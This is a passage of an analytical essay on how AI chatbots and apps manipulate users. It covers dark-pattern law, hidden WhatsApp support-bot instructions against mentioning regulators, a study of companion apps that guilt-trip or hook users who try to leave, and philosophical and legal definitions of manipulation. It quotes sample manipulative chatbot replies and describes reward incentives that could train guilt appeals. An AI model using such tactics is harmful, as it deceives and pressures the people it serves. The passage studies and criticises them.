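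The US District Court for the Western District of Washington entered the settlement as the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). The order records that the judge had ruled eight days earlier that Amazon broke a federal law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms. The judge never decided whether Amazon had made cancelling unlawfully hard, so the case is better evidence of what obstruction can cost a company than of where the legal limit lies.

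Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and a $1.5 billion fund for customers. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected, so the fund held about $43 per person. The order originally capped refunds at $51. Paying that much to all 35 million would take about $1.79 billion, so the fund could cover everyone only if enough people were owed less than the cap or never claimed. The order also guaranteed customers only $1 billion and returned anything left in the fund to Amazon, so the company might have paid as little as $2 billion, apart from running costs.

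Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order later raised the maximum refund to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments in September 2026.

The original order treated low use as a sign that a customer had never wanted Prime. It gave automatic refunds to people who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any year. People could also claim a refund if they had started to cancel online but not finished, or had accepted an offer to stay by mistake. Amazon's own records could help to identify both groups. A company could run much the same check to find out whether it was obstructing its customers.

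Amazon must now give customers a clear button for declining Prime. Cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. These terms last ten years and bind only Amazon. The FTC had made a general "click to cancel" rule, but an appeals court struck it down in the summer of 2025, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025).

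Strahilevitz proposes a similar rule for dark patterns in general, the symmetry principle. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should ask the same when they accept. If it advertises how many people took an offer, it should show how many refused just as prominently. Strahilevitz allows exceptions for options that few people want. That seems right, since an extra warning helps someone who is about to permanently delete ten years of photographs.

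### Deception and obstruction in conversation

The symmetry principle also applies to a walking coach. If typing "yes" starts the paid plan, typing "cancel" should end it. A coach could instead ask what went wrong, suggest a one-month pause, and explain where to find the settings, all without cancelling the plan. Each reply might look helpful by itself. Language models also misunderstand requests, so a user on their fifth attempt to cancel can't easily tell whether the coach is obstructing them or misunderstanding them, and may not care.

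Trick wording may be worse in a conversation with an AI system, because the same system writes the question and interprets the answer. For example, an AI coach might ask, "You don't want to lose your reminders, do you?" If the user says "no", the coach could take that as agreement to renew a subscription.

Omission is probably the hardest to detect. The Amazon order defines a fact as material if it is "likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". If someone asks an assistant to find shoes, the existence of a cheaper pair that fits just as well is clearly material. A persistent customer could find that pair by looking through a shop's website, but in a conversation the user sees only the pairs the assistant mentions.

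An assistant that praises its maker's products raises the same problem as the paid shoe review. If it would recommend a product whatever its quality, the recommendation carries no information, but a user who takes it for neutral advice will give it weight. Researchers have begun to measure this brand bias in language models. Some assistants can reasonably leave out competitors. A bank's chatbot, for example, can discuss only the bank's own accounts if customers know that it does.

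Operators can also instruct an assistant not to mention people's rights. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, described instructions that never appeared on screen but were in the code of help pages for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Saltman's company, Redact, has an interest in the subject because it sells software for deleting personal data, but copies of the pages in the Internet Archive still show the instructions.

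One instruction dealt with users who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. It was not to recommend contacting "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority". Under another instruction, once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws, even if the user brought them up. Yet The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) pointed out that WhatsApp tells users in its own privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to a regulator.

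WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The hidden text was gone by 18 October.

The reply is a fair defence of the instruction about lawyers. A chatbot that misreads a law could seriously harm a user, and WhatsApp did tell the chatbot to send users with legal questions to a qualified professional. The reply is a weaker defence of the instruction about regulators, because mentioning that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. Most of the 102 hidden passages Saltman counted were routine, and some protected users, such as one that barred the chatbot from suggesting a false age.

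Nobody has shown that the chatbot followed these instructions, since Saltman read them but did not test its answers. If it did, a European user who had lost their phone and asked how to delete their account would have been told to wait. The answer would have been true, but the user might well have concluded that they could do nothing else. They would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had been instructed to say this, because the instruction was revealed only by a bug.

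## Undue pressure: guilt, nagging and appeals to stay

Undue pressure means making refusal or delay unpleasant or burdensome without giving a reason that bears on the choice. People can fully understand an offer, see the button for refusing it, and still give in because refusing feels bad. The coach's fourth message, "I've been here for you every evening, and you've let us both down again", contains no new information about walking and only makes the user feel guilty for staying on the sofa.

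Unlike deception, undue pressure doesn't need a falsehood. A street fundraiser who follows a pedestrian for fifty metres saying "please" hasn't lied. Undue pressure is also milder than coercion, which takes an option away or threatens people with harm for choosing it. A coaching app that locked the user's phone until they had walked a mile would be coercing them.

Honest urging can be as insistent as pressure, but it gives reasons. "You told me you sleep better after a walk, and you've slept badly since Monday" may make the user uncomfortable, but the discomfort comes from facts that bear on whether to go out. Rewriting a message in the plainest, most neutral words helps to tell the two apart. The remark about sleep is still a reason to walk, while the guilt appeal only tells the user that they have missed some walks, which they already knew. Many messages mix the two. A coach that brings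 up the bad sleep four times in one evening is nagging, even though it started by giving a reason.

### How pressure works

Nagging works because the user has to refuse every time but only has to agree once. Suppose an app asks every day for permission to send notifications, with the buttons "Yes" and "Not now", and a user has a 5 percent chance of agreeing on any given day. The chance that they have agreed within 30 days is:

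1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

That overstates the effect, because people who have refused twenty times are probably firmer than average. But if half of all users would never agree and the other half have a 10 percent chance of agreeing each day, 5 percent of users agree to the first request and 48 percent have agreed by the thirtieth, even though it adds nothing to the first. Some will have changed their minds for good reasons, but others will have got tired of the question or hit the wrong button. A "Don't ask again" button would let firm refusers stop the requests, and its absence is a fair sign that the repetition is meant to wear users down.

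Some companies word the option to decline so that it embarrasses people, a technique designers call confirmshaming. An app might offer a fitness plan with the buttons "Yes, start my plan" and "No, I don't care about my health". Users understand what the second button does, but they can decline only by clicking an insulting and untrue statement about themselves. The mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment did this by making people state that they did not wish to protect their data. A chatbot can make the insult personal. If a user once mentioned wanting to get fit for a daughter's wedding, a coaching chatbot can ask whether the wedding has stopped mattering.

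A guilt appeal makes people feel responsible for hurting someone. People who feel guilty usually want to make amends, and the quickest way is to do what the speaker just asked. An AI system that tells a user who missed a walk "you've let us both down" implies that the user hurt it. No one has shown that a missed walk can hurt software, so the appeal adds deception to the pressure. The system can avoid this deception by mentioning real people, as in "your children need you to stay healthy". That appeal is partly a real reason to walk, and it may be harder to dismiss. Researchers who measure how often models manipulate people count appeals to guilt and fear as signs of manipulation.

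Conformity pressure uses other people's choices to influence someone. Those choices can be good evidence, since a full restaurant probably serves decent food, but people also dislike being the odd one out. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after a row of actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers in private. The actors' answers were just as informative in both versions, so a good deal of the effect must have come from reluctance to stand out. The coach's claim that nine out of ten users have already walked is false, but a true version could still pressure the user through this reluctance while telling them very little about their own evening.

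### Undue influence in law

Courts in England and the United States have long been able to set aside a contract or will obtained by abusing another person's trust or dependence. Lawyers call this abuse undue influence. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies a similar idea to everyday selling. It defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

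Such pressure is unlawful if it is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts must consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, any abusive language, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to cloud the consumer's judgement.

The directive also bans some practices regardless of their effect. A trader may not make "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media, or give customers the impression that they can't leave the premises until they have signed a contract. A trader also may not explicitly tell consumers that his or her job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. This is a guilt appeal, and it is banned as a form of pressure even if the claim is true.

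The legal definition is narrower than undue pressure as a whole because it requires a position of power. A shop with an insulting "No" button has no obvious power over a visitor who can close the page. A chatbot is more likely to have power over a lonely person who has confided in it every night for a year. The directive also covers only decisions connected with a product, such as whether to buy, keep or pay for it. The European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as one of these decisions. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but under that reading the directive could cover a message that keeps someone in a chat.

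### What AI companions do when users say goodbye

AI companion apps offer a chatbot to talk to as a friend, partner or fictional character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises studies of how these apps respond when a user is about to leave. A preliminary study of three apps found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and did so more often after longer conversations. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves, which an ordinary website doesn't get because its visitors close the tab without saying goodbye.

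The researchers audited 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. A GPT model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies and kept only the classifications they agreed on. The results therefore show how the apps respond to a simulated user after a brief first conversation.

The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent at PolyBuzz, 57 percent at Talkie, 31 percent at Replika, 26.5 percent at Character.ai and 13.5 percent at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none in 200 replies, though its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

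Some versions of the paper give a headline figure of 43 percent, while the newer text gives 37 percent. The counts for the individual apps support the lower figure. The five apps other than Flourish produced 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or 37.4 percent. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31 percent, so its inclusion or exclusion can't explain the higher figure. De Freitas's 2026 summary gives the share as "over one-third", which also fits 37 percent.

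The manipulative replies fell into six types. The rarest, at 3 percent, carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The researchers tested an example of each of the other five on people. The table combines the audit with two later experiments, one measuring how long people stayed and the other how much they would want to quit the app.

| Tactic | Key words of the reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
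|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | varied by experiment | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
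| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then picked one of three ready-made goodbyes and received one of the six replies at random. After that they could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. People stayed longer and sent more messages after every tactic than after the neutral reply. The "one more thing" hook had by far the largest effect. People who received it sent an average of 3.37 more messages than the neutral group, an increase of more than fourteen times that group's average of 0.23, and stayed about 82 seconds longer.

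The experiment has two weaknesses. First, participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and they were being paid for their time, so most probably had no urgent reason to go. Second, the neutral reply wished them a calm and peaceful day, which ends a conversation, while the other replies all left something open. Some of the extra messages may therefore be an effect of any reply that invites an answer. A fairer test of "one more thing" would compare it with a harmless open question, such as "What are you up to tonight?"

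### Curiosity, anger and good manners

People also rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then tested whether these feelings explained the longer conversations. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing" on messages, words and time. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment accounted for any of the effects. Because people reported their feelings afterward, this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups.

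The enjoyment result matters most in judging whether these replies are manipulative. If people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, the app's makers could argue that it had offered them something they wanted. A further experiment with 1,160 people confirmed that the "one more thing" hook raised curiosity and left enjoyment unchanged. The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to depend on rapport.

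The result for guilt is only partly reassuring, because people are unlikely to feel very guilty about leaving a chatbot they met fifteen minutes earlier. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. "I need you" might affect those users quite differently, and researchers can't learn how from fifteen-minute experiments.

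Good manners also seem to matter, although they weren't among the four feelings on the questionnaire. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to the manipulative message. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it. One person whose companion had just refused to let them go suggested meeting again after eight that evening. People usually wait for the other person to say goodbye too before they leave a conversation, and an app can take advantage of this by never quite saying it.

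Recognising the trick gives some protection. De Freitas reports that when people perceive a manipulative intent, they engage less out of curiosity.

### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app in which a user says goodbye and the companion replies. They then rated how likely they would be to quit the app and to warn others about it, and whether the company should be held legally liable. People reacted badly to the clingy and controlling replies. Those who read "I exist solely for you" rated their intention to quit at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply, and were much more willing to complain to others and hold the company liable.

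Readers found "One more thing" more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did no measurable damage on any of these ratings. It held people longest and harmed the company least, so a company that selected for high engagement and few complaints would soon drop "I need you" and keep "One more thing." Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark patterns posed the same problem, because they brought in customers without making them angry.

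One reason the hook was rated no worse than the neutral reply may be that the neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather cold for a companion. A warmer goodbye might have made the hook look worse. The ratings also come from people imagining an app they don't use. Still, they give a company little reason to expect that customers will punish the subtler tactics on their own.

The studies don't establish whether the replies come from the companies' instructions or from the models' training. Flourish shows that an app can work without such replies, but it is only one app, and it may differ from the others in many ways besides its purpose.

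### Friends say "leaving already?" too

The most common tactic in the audit was "premature exit", which includes remarks like "leaving already?" A host who says this to a departing guest is usually being kind, so a sceptic could fairly say that the researchers relabelled ordinary warmth as manipulation and inflated their headline figure by counting it.

One reply is that the friend's feeling is real. A guest may want to stay for the sake of a friend who will be sad to see them go, so "leaving already?" gives them a reason to stay. There is no good evidence that a companion app is sad when its user logs off, so its "I need you" only looks like such a reason.

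That reply is weaker for users who know they are talking to software. Someone who has chosen a jealous vampire as a companion may want it to protest when they leave, just as people want a ghost story to frighten them. The audit picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of them may have been playing a part. But the user's goodbye is not part of the story. When someone says they need to sleep, the app could let them go and save the character's protest for the next day.

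The provider may also profit from the delay. Profit alone doesn't make the request wrong, since a café owner gains when a customer stays for a second coffee, and nobody minds being asked. But a café owner who pushes too hard can see the customer's face, will have to meet them again, and eventually wants to close. An app can ask at every goodbye, at any hour. If each of a million goodbyes a day led to 82 more seconds of use, the gain found in the experiment, the total would be almost 23,000 extra hours daily. A company that earns money from time spent in the app has a reason to keep whichever wording adds those hours.

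These replies leave room for some warmth. "Goodnight, it was nice talking to you" causes no trouble, and even a single "so soon?" does little harm. The case against "I exist solely for you" is much stronger, because the message claims a need that nobody has reason to believe in, makes leaving feel cruel, and benefits the company if it works. The 37 percent figure hides this difference by counting both kinds of message together. Users can also ask an app to pressure them, as some do with exercise, but nobody in the audit had asked for help staying in the chat.

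### Do companion-chatbot laws reach pressure?

The first American laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and suicide. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours as it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

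California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), it requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

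Neither law stops a chatbot from begging its user to stay. The break reminder comes closest, but an app could show the reminder and then have the companion say how lonely it will be. Disclosure corrects the false belief that a chatbot is human, but most participants in the farewell experiments already knew that Jessie was an AI system, and the hook still worked on them.

Both states went further in the autumn of 2026, though only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators who admit users under 18 to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to be capable of emotion, flattering the child excessively, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. By default, operators must turn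 off push notifications and limit children to one hour a session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. These defaults address nagging more directly than a rule about wording would. Penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a second law on 28 October. The version published by the New York State Senate (2026) forbids operators to offer minors a chatbot that suggests it has human emotions, makes "emotional appeals", flatters users, or tells them what they want to hear (sycophancy). Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

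These rules clearly cover "I exist solely for you, remember?", but they may not cover the tactic that worked best. A chatbot that says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" claims no emotion and isn't obviously making an emotional appeal. In California, a prosecutor could argue that the message discourages a child from taking a break, but the operator could answer that it only delays the break. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, sees a similar problem with the New York law and questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

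New York's law may also block some useful help. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service, so it probably applies to a walking coach with a sixteen-year-old user. One clause bars the system from using information about a minor's health that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop the coach from using a father's heart attack to make the user feel guilty three weeks after the user mentioned it, but also from remembering on Tuesday evening that the user hurt a knee on Monday.

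California's Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, and its text gives no later date for the deletion. California therefore seems to require neither the old break reminders nor the new limits in the first half of 2027.

Adults get some of this protection incidentally. Once the new duties apply, a California operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must treat all of them as children, and New York allows the forbidden features only for users the operator has verified are adults. An adult who passes the age check loses this protection. Both states still require the notices and the suicide protocol for that user, but neither companion law restricts what the chatbot may say to keep them from leaving.

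## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The coach's invented deadline and its guilt appeal both look like manipulation, but the deadline works only while the user believes it. The guilt appeal hides nothing and can work even when the user sees exactly what the coach is trying to do. Philosophers have found it hard to say what the two have in common, but a developer who wants to forbid manipulation needs some idea of what it includes.

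The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the problem through the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation. Most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, but none easily accounts for all of Irving's tactics.

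### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Their argument starts with persuasion and coercion. A manager who offers staff overtime pay leaves the decision to them, while one who points a gun at them leaves only one acceptable option. In both cases, the staff know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they acted. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when deciding. An influence can therefore take over their decision-making only if they are unaware of it or misunderstand it.

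Their best example is about a martini lover who plans an evening of drinking and agrees that it's a bad idea. Friends know that this person worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person makes the good decision to stay sober, but would still feel manipulated on finding out why the articles had appeared. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink behave badly but don't manipulate, because the drinker knows what they are trying to do.

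Guilt trips are the main difficulty for this view. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He hides nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it puts guilt trips that people can resist in the same category as weak arguments.

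Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt. Suppose a car salesman plays on his customers' pride. If influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, he manipulates a trusting customer but not a shrewd one who notices, although he did the same thing to both. A company could reduce manipulation by teaching its customers to spot it, without changing its own behaviour. Susser and colleagues can call the salesman's failure with the shrewd customer an attempt at manipulation, and a rule can forbid attempts, as the law does with fraud. But then the rule depends on what the salesman tried to do rather than on what the customer noticed.

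Some AI researchers define manipulation by a hidden aim rather than by the method used. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. This definition works for a shopping assistant with a secret sponsor, but not for the walking coach, whose user asked for help with walking and knows what the coach is trying to achieve. Even the invented deadline wouldn't count as manipulation, so long as the only aim is the walk. A rule for coaches therefore has to cover methods as well as aims.

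### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. Anyone who deliberately distorts these states also undermines the decisions people base on them.

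The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's clearest example of manipulation is Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The account also explains all three of the coach's bad messages. The invented deadline and the false claim about other users create false beliefs, and the guilt appeal creates misplaced guilt. The guilt appeal is still manipulative if the user sees it coming, because guilt can be misplaced even when the user knows who caused it.

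Philosophers disagree about which standard determines what counts as faulty. In Noggle's original version, the standard is the influencer's own view, so someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. Others apply an objective standard. The difference matters when a language model repeats a mistaken health claim from its training text, because it is hard to establish whether the model believes the claim. Checking the claim itself is much easier, but an objective standard also counts honest mistakes as manipulation.

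Nagging is harder to explain. Someone who allows notifications at the thirtieth request may believe nothing false and be as annoyed as the situation warrants. Noggle argues in the more recent "Mistake Account", published in 2025, that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their own better judgement. This fits a user who has sensibly decided to rest a sore knee but goes out because the coach won't stop asking. It doesn't fit the person who allows notifications to get some peace. The app has done something wrong, but that user hasn't made a mistake, because one tap may be a reasonable way to stop an app that would otherwise ask every day for ever.

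### Careless influence

Klenk argues that whether an action is manipulative should depend on the attitude of the person who performs it. People manipulate when they want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reason to do so. They would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed none. The guilt-tripping father and the car salesman both have this attitude, since they care only whether the method works.

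Software companies often choose messages this way. Suppose a company tries two hundred notifications and keeps the ten that bring back the most users. The ten may include true reminders, false deadlines and guilt trips, and the company has kept them all for the same reason. Klenk asks whether notifications from Headspace, a meditation app, exist to show users a reason to meditate or to increase use of the app no matter what.

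The definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour, including much of what parents do with small children and much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this but holds that manipulation in this sense need not be wrong. This position is coherent, but it makes the definition a poor basis for a ban, because a ban would need another test to separate the acceptable cases from the rest.

Klenk's definition can also count a true and useful message as manipulation. Suppose a company's tests show that "Rain is likely from nine, so you may want to go now" gets users to take more walks than any other message. The company keeps it for that reason alone, without caring whether it is true. By Klenk's definition, the company is manipulating its users. That seems wrong about the message, though right about the company, because it would switch to a lie if the lie led to more walks.

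### Too little room for reflection

Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". On this view, people are entitled to make up their own minds, and an influence that depends on their not thinking keeps them from deciding for themselves.

The wording of medical risks illustrates this definition. Some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. A surgeon who picks the wording to get consent is relying on the patient not to notice that both figures describe the same risk. The definition also allows for degrees, so a seven-minute deadline can be more manipulative than a week-long one even if both are real.

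Susser and colleagues point out that the word "sufficiently" is a problem because it already contains a judgement about what people deserve. Sunstein thinks manipulation may be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But if tricking the kidnapper was justified, the trick presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so it wasn't manipulation by his definition. Susser and colleagues would rather call it manipulation and weigh the harm against the benefit.

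Klenk objects that many influences involve no reflection but don't manipulate anyone. Someone who shouts "Car!" at a pedestrian wants them to jump without thinking it over. Sunstein could fairly answer that half a second leaves no room for more reflection. But anyone applying the test must first decide how much reflection each situation calls for, and two people reading the same message from a coach could easily disagree about that.

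### Process harm and outcome harm

These definitions describe how influence works, but a regulator may care more about its effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures process harm and outcome harm separately. Process harm is undermining someone's ability to reason and decide, whatever they end up doing. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes what a person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

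Suppose the coach sends its invented deadline to 1,000 users. Of these, 900 ignore it, 99 take a pleasant walk they would otherwise have skipped, and one goes out and slips on ice. By this account, all 1,000 suffer process harm and one suffers outcome harm. It may seem odd to say the message harmed people who ignored it, and it might be better to say the coach tried to wrong them. Still, process harm is a useful category in testing because developers can count manipulative messages before they release a system. Most injuries would only show up after release, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure how often it happens.

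Akbulut and colleagues build on El-Sayed and colleagues' *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which concentrates on process harms. It traces these harms to mechanisms, the ways a message acts on a person, and then to the model features that contribute to each mechanism. In the coach's guilt appeal, for example, the mechanism is misplaced guilt, and one contributing feature is the model's tendency to write as if it had feelings. Developers can train the model not to claim that it is hurt, even though they can't control how guilty a user feels.

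Manipulation can seem wrong even when it leads to a good outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would forgive him but still think it would have been better to help her honestly. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something always counts against it, though other considerations may outweigh that.

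Irving's excuse would be hard to apply to an AI coach. Irving had to use whatever he could think of, but a language model can write a true reminder as quickly as a false deadline. Even if every honest message failed, the result would usually be one missed walk.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright, and its test depends heavily on outcomes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions of Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

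1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

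There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The ban can apply even when people notice the technique but can't resist it.

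The guidelines contrast all this with "lawful persuasion", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. A coach can therefore be warm, and even stirring, if it is open about what it is doing.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how it adds up over time. The coach's invented deadline is deceptive and may well change what the user does, but a twenty-minute walk rarely hurts anyone, so Article 5 would not normally apply. It might apply if the coach knew that the user had a heart condition and used a false claim to get them to walk in a heatwave.

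Companion apps that urge users to stay when they try to leave are harder to judge. An extra minute of chat is trivial, but cumulative effects count, and a year of lost sleep might be significant. A regulator would still have to link the lost sleep to the app's replies.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Loneliness isn't on that list, though a system that exploits it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

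The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that further prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 and that the 2025 guidelines don't cover them.

A high threshold makes sense for an outright ban, especially since consumer law already covers many lesser tricks, but much less sense as a company's own definition of manipulation. A coach trained to avoid only what Article 5 forbids could still send all three of the bad messages on an ordinary evening.

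### Does manipulation need intent?

Although the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that someone must mean to manipulate, DLA Piper notes that the guidelines don't require human intent to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban can apply even if the company never intended harm, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. False statements that a model makes up by accident aren't prohibited if the provider has warned users about them.

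Philosophers have also weakened the requirement of intent. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a manipulator to aim at getting their way while being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, yet it seems fair to call her manipulative. If Manne is right, a lack of conscious intentions wouldn't rule out manipulation by a language model.

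The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests designs and keeps those that increase a metric, such as time spent on a platform. Such an algorithm could easily select designs that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, or that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care, which has the practical advantage of identifying someone who can fix the problem.

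Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them couldn't grasp causes. If they can't, every attempt they make to influence people is careless, and therefore manipulative. Today's language models can explain why an evening walk might help someone sleep, and drop the argument if the user says they already sleep well. This weakens Klenk's premise, though it doesn't settle whether a model aims at anything.

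*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It describes each in terms that researchers might be able to test, and avoids the question of whether machines have minds.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Suppose developers reward the coach for every walk that the phone records. If making the user feel guilty leads to a walk, the coach is rewarded, so it has an incentive to cause guilt even though nobody mentioned guilt in its instructions. If the developers instead rewarded messages that careful raters found accurate and useful, a message that made the user feel guilty would be rewarded only if the raters liked it.

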